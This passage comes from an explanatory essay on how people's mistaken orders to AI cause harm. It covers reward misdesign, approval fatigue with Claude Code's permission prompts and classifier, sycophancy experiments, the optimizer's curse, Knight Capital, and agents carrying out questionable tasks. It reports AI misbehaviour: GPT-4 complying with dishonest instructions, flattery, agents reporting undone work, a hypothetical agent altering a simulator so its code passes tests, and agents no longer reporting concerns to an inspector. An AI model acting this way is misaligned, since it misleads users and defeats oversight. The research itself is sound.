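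Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to see themselves as honest, which leads many to give up a dishonest gain. Someone who writes the rules has to enter a 6 next to a roll of 1, and can hardly miss that this is a lie. Turning a dial towards profit only expresses a wish for more money, and the machine can then lie to get it without the person ever having to put the lie into words.

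A later experiment fits this explanation less well. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter described their own instructions as asking for cheating. That is close to the rate for explicit rules, although a written instruction can be just as vague as a dial. Perhaps writing a sentence makes people think about what they are asking for, while a dial presents the dishonest option ready-made. The experiment also showed no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people to.

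In research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 carried out 93%. Many of the people refused even though they could earn a bonus for complying. Someone who delegates to a machine instead of a person may therefore lose the objections a colleague would have raised.

How much of this is bias and how much is disguised intent depends on what the participants understood. They were paid only for the numbers reported, so the machine could not increase their pay without lying. Most people in a separate group correctly predicted what a machine trained on each set of data would do. Both facts suggest that participants knew, or could easily have realized, that they were asking for false reports, and to that extent they were misusing the machine to earn a few cents.

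The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups were alike apart from the method. If about 75% of people stay honest when writing rules and only 15% when setting a dial, then about 60 in every 100 would ask for dishonesty through the dial but would not write it as a rule. Many of them might have changed the setting if they had seen the equivalent rule, which meets part of the test for principal error. But their ignorance was convenient for them and easy to fix, so disguised intent seems the better description for most of them in the die-roll task.

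Outside the laboratory, people can more easily be sincerely mistaken about how an AI will pursue a vague goal, because such a goal can usually be achieved honestly too. Köbis and colleagues mention a program for setting rents that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and engaged in unlawful price-fixing. Landlords might have given it the same order whether they had guessed how it worked, avoided asking, or assumed that it simply estimated market rents well.

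### Goals written as formulas

Writing the goal as a formula removes the vagueness, but experts often get the formula wrong. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible, and the reward function is the formula that awards them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine reward functions that researchers had published for self-driving cars and used them to score two scenarios. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

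Suppose a car earns one point per metre on a one-kilometre trip and loses P points if it crashes. Staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 1,000, and crashing halfway scores 500 − P. A penalty of 100 might seem severe to the designer next to one point per metre, but crashing halfway would then score 400, which is more than the car gets for staying parked.

Raising P to 1,500 fixes that comparison, since the crash now scores −1,000. But a car that crashes on half its trips will average

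0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = 0

which is the same as a parked car. This car covers 1.5 kilometres per crash. In general, driving and parking tie in this example when the car covers P metres per crash. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can average 100,000 kilometres between crashes must therefore set P at 100 million. People who respond weakly to scale are unlikely to choose such a number by feel.

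Knox and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the nine published functions and compared the results with accident statistics. Even under the strictest function, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so real road safety is the wrong standard for it.

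Small penalties for crashing have a practical use, because a program that is still learning crashes constantly and a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to the realistic value as the driving improves. The published functions did not separate a temporary teaching aid from the real goal in this way. Thirteen of the 19 papers in the wider review used rewards for particular habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

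All eight research teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Trial and error catches obvious failures, but a faulty reward function may look fine only because the program is not yet good enough to exploit it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 experts design reward functions and found that 68% had fitted theirs too closely to one learning algorithm or its settings.

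The experts also tended to judge each step separately, but learning algorithms maximise the total over all steps. Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point for each step it spends beside a door and 10 points for going through, after which the task ends. The numbers seem sensible, since being near the door is good and going through is better. But a robot that stands beside the door for 100 steps collects 100 points, far more than it would get by going straight through. Many of the experts in the study made errors of this general kind, and their formulas did not describe the task they had in mind.

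More recent work tries to catch such errors or to have AI write the instructions and goals instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's stated preferences between possible outcomes. The measure can detect a badly written reward function, but it can't detect mistakes in the preferences themselves, and it can mislead if they don't reflect what the person truly believes.

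AI models can also write the reward formula, check what a program learns from it and revise it over several rounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such methods and reports that their rewards usually lead to far higher benchmark scores than human-written ones. But the benchmark's own scoring formula may be wrong. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, nine trained programs earned at least 75% of the available score, and two human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. The raters were members of the research team, but a simpler check supports their judgment. When the researchers programmed the robot by hand to hop backwards or rock in place, it earned a comparable score.

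In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One program with an AI-written reward scored well on the benchmark's main formula, even though the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The program scored poorly on a second formula, which was meant to reflect what patients would like.

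## Do people notice their own mistakes once the AI is at work?

A bad instruction does less harm if the person who gave it notices the mistake in time. People usually have some chances to notice, because many agents ask for permission before acting, nearly all show their results, and people often discuss a plan with an AI before committing to it.

### Approving one step at a time

In its original default setting, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at the requests.

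Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested attention directly, using a research vendor to run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, an AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

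Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole picture.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%. A reviewer who pays this little attention adds very little protection beyond the classifier.

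The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

Approving an AI's requests without reading them can be a reasonable use of time, just as a manager can reasonably skim a memo. If it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, preventing one accident takes about 56 hours of reading. But a manager can usually tell a memo from a contract at a glance, while a user has to decide whether to read a request before knowing how much is at stake.

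Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rejection rate for single requests. This suggests that people are still able to review the agent's work attentively, and that the form of the request affects whether they do. Plans come up less often, usually before the work starts, and describe what the agent will do in terms users can compare with what they wanted. A request to approve a command interrupts users in the middle of something else, and they have to work out what the command would do. The difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone, though, because plans probably contain more to object to and some rejections may only be requests for a small change. Even after reading a plan carefully, the shopkeeper would still approve checking prices every second.

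People want an AI agent to ask before some actions more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor, rating this wish 4.65 out of 5 on average. They cared less about being asked which file to hand in for a grade, where more was at stake but they could verify the answer themselves. Some regretted not seeing a preview before the agent acted, even when they rated the result as successful. The sample is small and the students were new to agents, but their answers suggest that people want to approve the few actions that other people will see and that nobody can undo, which are harder to notice when a system asks about every command.

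Anthropic published its figures to justify its upcoming switch to the classifier as the default in place of permission requests. It compared the classifier with an average user clicking through those requests. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no code of their own to protect, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Real users' settings also suggest little interest in reviewing commands, as a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Anthropic was more guarded about the classifier in its earlier post. The classifier had let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and Anthropic wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

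The classifier also does little about users' own mistakes, because it judges actions by what the user wants. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. If the user did consent, and the order itself is the mistake, the same check may let the action through. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also leaves out harm that users explicitly ordered by mistake. It counted only seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained such an action, against 2.4% of those with the classifier.

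### Judging the result

Finished work gives people more evidence of mistakes than a single command does, but the worst problems may be the hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure among 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. They then gave each of 73 experienced users scenarios showing five of these kinds and asked how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

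People tended to rate the kinds of failure they considered more serious as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. They rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done as both serious and hard to notice. They rated asking for permission too often as among the least serious.

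These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether the participants would have caught the failures in practice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. The participants may also have judged some failures serious because they were hard to see.

People's memories of failures were a poor guide to what they had experienced. Before seeing any scenarios, the 73 participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said it had happened to them. Even with a reminder, people can report only the failures they noticed. One participant in 14 said an agent had exposed private information, which could mean that such leaks are rare or that users seldom find out.

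A principal's own false belief is harder to spot in finished work than these failures by agents. An experiment with programmers shows that such a belief can last through weeks of direct experience.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. Beforehand, the developers predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI had actually taken 19% longer.

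The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if it was only 2%, developers who thought they had saved 20% of their time were far off. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once. They never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way, so they had nothing to compare their impression with. Most people who direct an AI are in this position. A manager who has an agent write a report one way sees how that report turned out, but can only guess how it would have turned out if the agent had written it differently.

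The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, began another experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks.

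People may be no better at judging their own speed now that the tools are faster. METR still warns that developers' estimates of large speedups can be quite unreliable. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, which can differ from how much faster they work. For example, someone might use AI to spend an hour building an elaborate dashboard that they would never have bothered to build by hand. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the workers reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That may be right, but the developers in the first trial got a similar self-assessment wrong.

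### Asking the AI for a second opinion

People who doubt their own judgment often ask somebody else, and many now ask a chatbot. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

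Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to test how such agreement affects people. Participants received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour in a conflict. The table shows how those who received endorsement differed from those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
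| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict from their own life, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither the tone of the reply nor being told that it came from an AI made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

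None of the experiments had a neutral comparison group, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues looked at neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Likewise, if an agent carries out an order without comment, the person who gave it may take the silence as a sign that the order was sound.

Participants trusted the endorsing AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "honest". Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). They had 3,285 people talk with chatbots about topics such as gun control, abortion and immigration. Some chatbots agreed with the participant and others challenged them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs, according to Hedrih's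 *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). Agreement made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenge had the opposite effect. Yet participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Someone with a mistaken plan is therefore likely to discount an adviser who could correct it.

### How agreement hides an error

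Rathje and colleagues' last experiment, with 1,183 people, compared chatbots that only validated the participant's view with chatbots that supplied facts in support of it. Validation made the conversation enjoyable, but one-sided facts were mainly what made attitudes more extreme and certain, so a chatbot could have most of that effect without complimenting the user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this works with a version of Wason's number puzzle. The 557 participants had to guess a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed. The rule was "all three numbers are even". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another example that obeyed the rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot picked its examples.

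| Examples from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot, with no guidance | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, given no special instructions, had about the same effect as one told to confirm whatever people believed. In another group, the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of them found the rule. They did no worse than people with the ordinary chatbot, which again suggests that the choice of examples does more harm than the praise.

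How a chatbot picks its examples affects whether participants notice a wrong guess. Suppose the only numbers available are the even numbers from 2 to 20, and a participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". Eight triples fit this guess, from 2, 4, 6 to 16, 18, 20. The true rule allows any three even numbers, in any order and with repeats, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples. A random one of these has a 99.2% chance of contradicting the guess, but a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess will never contradict it.

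The problem gets worse if the participant assumes that the examples are random. Any particular triple that fits the narrow rule would come up one time in eight under that rule, but only one time in 1,000 under the true rule. Each new example therefore seems to multiply the odds in favour of the wrong rule by 125. The participant's reasoning is correct except for the assumption about how the chatbot chose the examples.

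Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about perfect reasoners who make this assumption. They write h for a possible rule, d₀ for the evidence a person starts with and d₁ for an example that the chatbot picks to match the person's guess. Averaged over all the guesses people might make and the examples they might get,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is how probable people think a rule is after seeing the example, and the right side is how probable they thought it before. So on average, the conversation brings people no closer to the truth, although each person grows surer of their own guess. This happens even to people with no confirmation bias.

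The puzzle is abstract, and little depended on the answer. Also, 16% of the people given random examples dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. Even so, the same thing could easily happen at work. If the shopkeeper asks an agent for evidence that rivals change their prices quickly, it may return ten genuine cases of a price that changed within the last minute and leave out the thousands of prices that had stayed the same all week.

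### When the AI has learned from people's errors

An AI can also learn a human error from its training data and amplify it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports several experiments on this, with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or happy overall. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

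The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a picture gives little clue to what a person will answer, the best prediction is the more common answer. If 53% of answers are "sad" and nothing else distinguishes them, always predicting "sad" is right 53% of the time, while predicting "sad" for a random 53% of the pictures is right only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". The program then answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

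New participants then did the task alongside the biased program. On their own, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program, this rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% by the end. They answered each set before seeing the program's answer, so they had gradually taken on its bias rather than copied it. The rate did not rise significantly when participants saw other people's answers instead.

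Another experiment asked people to estimate what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. People overstated the share by 0.6 percentage points on their own, and by 2.7 points when they worked with a program that overstated it by about 25 points. An accurate program cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to where people started, the two programs had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Most apparently did not realise how much the biased program had affected them.

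These were quick judgments about faces and dots, and the people who gave the first answers were not the ones who later worked with the program. An agent that learns from one manager's past decisions would return that manager's own bias to the same person. If the manager has tended to order slightly too much stock, the agent may suggest ordering even more, and the manager may see the suggestion as independent support.

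### Does a flattering AI still execute faithfully?

That depends on what the person asked for. Suppose the shopkeeper orders a refresh every second, and the agent calls this a shrewd competitive move and carries it out. The agent faithfully did what the shopkeeper said and meant. Praising the order was a separate fault, and it makes the shopkeeper's mistake harder to correct.

Now suppose the shopkeeper first asks whether every second is too often, and the agent says it is ideal. The shopkeeper was asking for an honest opinion, so the agent has not carried out the request faithfully. Batista and Griffiths note that sycophancy can defeat the purpose of asking for a second opinion, because the person doesn't get the independent view they wanted. The bad advice was the AI's own mistake if a competent agent with the same information would have warned about the load on the data service, but it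 was misalignment if the agent knew better and said otherwise to please the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper may still have started with a false belief, in which case the harm has two causes.

Agreement can also be what someone asked for. A nervous speaker may want encouragement five minutes before a talk rather than a list of weak points. Batista and Griffiths accept that going along with the user's ideas is often right in creative work.

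When people ask for an opinion but prefer praise, it is hard to say whether flattery gives them what they want. Participants in both sets of experiments liked the agreeing chatbots better, but they also described these chatbots as objective or saw them as unbiased. This suggests that they valued the agreement because they took it for an honest judgment. If so, they enjoyed the flattery but did not get the opinion they meant to ask for.

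## Why can the same human error cost more when a capable AI carries it out?

If nobody notices that an order is mistaken, the damage depends on how much of it is carried out before something stops it. A human assistant works through the order one case at a time, considers a handful of options, and may complain. A capable agent can apply it to thousands of cases, compare thousands of options, finish within minutes, and raise no objection. Any of these differences can make the error more harmful, but only under certain conditions.

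### One judgment applied to many cases

Suppose an online shop refunds customers for 10,000 damaged parcels. Its staff assess each parcel separately, and their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of $10. These errors mostly cancel out. Averaging n independent errors divides their standard deviation by √n, which here is 100, so the average refund is typically off by about 10 cents and the total by about $1,000.

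Now suppose the manager makes a single judgment, just as accurate as the staff's, and an agent applies it to all 10,000 parcels. Like a bias, the chance error in that judgment shifts every refund in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out. The average refund is off by about $10 and the total by about $100,000.

Copying the error leaves the typical customer no worse off, because their refund is wrong by about $10 either way. It hurts whoever bears the total, especially when a large total does disproportionate damage, such as bankrupting the shop.

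It also matters less if the staff's errors were never independent. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Errors by staff who learned from the same handbook might have a correlation of 0.25. Their average refund would be off by about $5 even over 10,000 parcels, and a single instruction would only double that error. The manager can also take a week to get a single instruction right, which nobody could do for each parcel, and one correction fixes every later case.

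### Searching for the option that looks best

An agent can compare far more options than a person can and pick the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when people choose this way, the option they pick will on average be worth less than they estimated, even if their estimates have no bias. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is therefore the one with the highest error. It averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing.

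The curse is weaker when the options really differ. According to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their paper, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart and to 0.07 when they lie three units apart. (The original paper had put the first of these figures at only 0.22.)

In a larger search, the true values usually vary as well. Let V be an option's true value and X the error in judging it, both independent and standard normal, which means that they average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The option then appears to be worth U = V + X, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best-looking of 10 options appears to be worth 1.41 × 1.54 = 2.18. V and X contribute equally to the spread of U, so on average each accounts for half of a high score:

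E[V | U] = U/2

| Options compared | What the best-looking one seems to be worth | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The disappointment grows with the number of options, but so does the true value of the option chosen, so more search still helps here. The person's only mistake is to expect too much, which does harm mainly if they rely on that expectation, for example by borrowing against it.

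The result changes if the principal overlooks a cost that grows with the visible benefit. A factory owner might ask an agent for the cleaning product that removes the most dirt, not knowing that strong cleaners corrode the machines. To isolate this effect, suppose the owner can judge the visible benefit B perfectly, and B is again standard normal, measured relative to the average product. If the overlooked cost is 1.5 times B, the product's true worth is

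B − 1.5B = −0.5B

Among 10 products, the one with the highest visible benefit has an average visible benefit of 1.54, so it is worth −0.77 on average. Among 1,000 products, those averages are 3.24 and −1.62. A product picked at random would be worth zero on average.

Measuring the benefit more accurately makes this worse. If the owner's estimates had the same random errors as before, the chosen products would be worth −0.54 and −1.15, because those errors make the search less likely to find the most corrosive product.

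In general, the effect of more search depends on the average true worth W of the options with a given score U. If E[W | U] rises with the score, more search helps, and if it falls, more search hurts. With normally distributed quantities like these, it is a straight line with slope

Cov(W, U) / Var(U)

so search hurts whenever true worth and score have a negative covariance. In the cleaning example, that happens once the overlooked cost exceeds the visible benefit.

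The relationship can also be curved. If a benefit of B brings an overlooked harm of B²/3, a benefit of 1.5 leaves a net gain of 0.75, a benefit of 3 leaves no net gain, and a benefit of 4 leaves a net loss of 1.33. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for some common search methods, such as picking the best of n answers, more search either always helps, always hurts, or switches between the two exactly once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example with known values, in which a faulty score is used to pick the best output from a sample. As the sample grew, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.68, then fell towards 0.10. With a different faulty score, the true reward fell from the start.

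Errors unrelated to true value can make a search useless, but they do not make its result worse than a random pick on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are rare enough, and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, more search keeps improving the choice. If they are common enough compared with extreme true values, the choice ends up no better than average. For example, someone who searches a million price quotes for the cheapest will probably find a misplaced decimal point. Kwa and colleagues looked for such extremes in two AI models that score other models' answers and found no clear sign of them, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

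### Goals that leave something out

People rarely list everything they care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world but tells a robot about only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, and the robot keeps improving the ones it was told about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every unmentioned feature ends at its lowest possible level. If any of an unmentioned feature were left, the robot could trade it for a little more of something on its list.

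Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The site's total value is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and wellbeing, a total of 16. If the designers mention only revenue and engagement, the robot shifts resources towards those two. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, but the robot keeps going until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

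In this example the loss is limited because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero. The main theorem covers features that can get much worse. If an unmentioned feature can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push total value below any given level. This holds if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit. It applies whether the principal forgot to mention a feature or did not know that it mattered.

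Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can hold every unmentioned feature constant, its gains are real. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the objective to name whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement up to a point, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the objective.

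A newer theorem by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concerns how much a person would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed goal safe. It applies to goals that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. The theorem gives a minimum for the information needed:

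information ≥ D / p

Here p is the best average chance of bringing about one particular outcome, and D measures the gap between the required safety level and the level the agent would deliver by maximising an arbitrary goal. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale where 1 is best, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the person would have to convey at least 2.3 million bits, about as much as the text of a short novel.

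Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger than that, perhaps millions of terabytes. Their basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is unrealistic for human preferences. They argue that grouping similar outcomes would not reduce the requirement much, but they leave most forms of generalisation to future work. They also prove that a less capable agent can do some good with very little information, which again suggests a turning point in capability rather than harm at every level.

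### Errors that outrun the people who could stop them

When an error causes damage at a steady rate, the total damage is roughly the damage per minute times the number of minutes until someone stops it. A fast system increases the damage per minute, and people's reaction time limits how soon they can stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened with ordinary software at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

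Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' share orders to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that signaled to this function when an order was complete, without retesting the rest. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on.

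When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out trades for them. In about 45 minutes, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each order. A clerk placing one wrong trade a minute would have made 45 in that time. Knight lost more than $460 million.

People had some chance to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those as well. Presumably somebody believed that the new code was at fault. If so, this was a clear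 principal error, and the servers carried it out immediately.

The SEC concluded that without proper controls, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had no automatic limit that would have halted the program, although one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies. Speed matters much less when such a limit exists, or when people can easily undo what the system did. A slow system offers little protection if nobody is watching it.

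### Objections that nobody raises

People who carry out orders also judge them. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that subordinates are often expected to question or even override illegal or unethical orders. They also question orders that are merely odd. A warehouse worker who receives an order for 5,000 chairs may ask whether the manager meant 50.

Large tasks used to need many people, any of whom might catch a mistake in their instructions. If ten people work on an order and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting the error and speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one AI agent with the same 10% chance does the work instead, the chance falls to 10%. Using ten copies of the agent may not help much, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

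This loss is small where staff rarely spoke up anyway. If each of the ten had only a 1% chance of objecting, the group would have caught the error less than 10% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues note that juniors in aviation and medicine often keep quiet when a superior has far more authority. They expect AI agents to be reluctant to object too, and warn that agents can pass a mistaken order down a chain of delegation, each acting as "an unthinking router".

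Moving work onto digital systems can also stop people from objecting. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes the concern that such systems may leave no one able to disobey, including the people who use them. A clerk can sometimes break a rule to help a customer in trouble, but not if the software prevents it.

In the die-roll research by Köbis and colleagues, GPT-4 carried out far more of the orders than people did, but those orders were dishonest rather than mistaken. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing mistaken orders in *Just Do It!?*, where they gave nine AI models 90 computer tasks that a careful assistant would have questioned. In one, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everybody full access to them. The table shows how often some of the models set out to do something they should have questioned, and how often they fully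 carried it out.

| Model | Set out to do it | Fully carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |

Llama, a small model, was as likely as o4-mini to attempt the tasks but usually failed to finish them, which protected the user. Claude Opus 4 was more capable and also more careful, so greater capability does not always come with less care. Shayegani and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. They tested no human assistants, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

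More recent tests suggest that an AI can refuse a bad order without telling anyone. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes simulated workplace scenarios that researchers ran at several points during a model's training. In one scenario, at least 99% of agents refused to sign a doctored safety report at every stage. In another, agents had the chance to take control from a human committee. None did, but the share of runs in which any agent reported a concern to an independent inspector fell from 100% early in training to at most 7% later. A human employee who refuses usually has to explain why, and the boss often learns of the mistake from that explanation.

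### When capability prevents the harm

A more capable AI may also better understand what people want and foresee consequences they missed. Anthropic relies partly on this. Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Claude to be able to "identify the best possible action" in situations that rules don't cover.

The search example supports this argument. An agent that accounts for the full cost of strong cleaners corroding the machines will choose the mildest product. That product is worth +0.77 on average with 10 options and +1.62 with 1,000, so more search now helps as much as it previously hurt. But the agent needs enough information about the cost to change its ranking. If it counts only half the cost, it scores each product at B − 0.75B = 0.25B and still chooses the strongest cleaner, with the same result as before. The switch from strongest to mildest is this abrupt only because the example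 makes cost exactly proportional to benefit.

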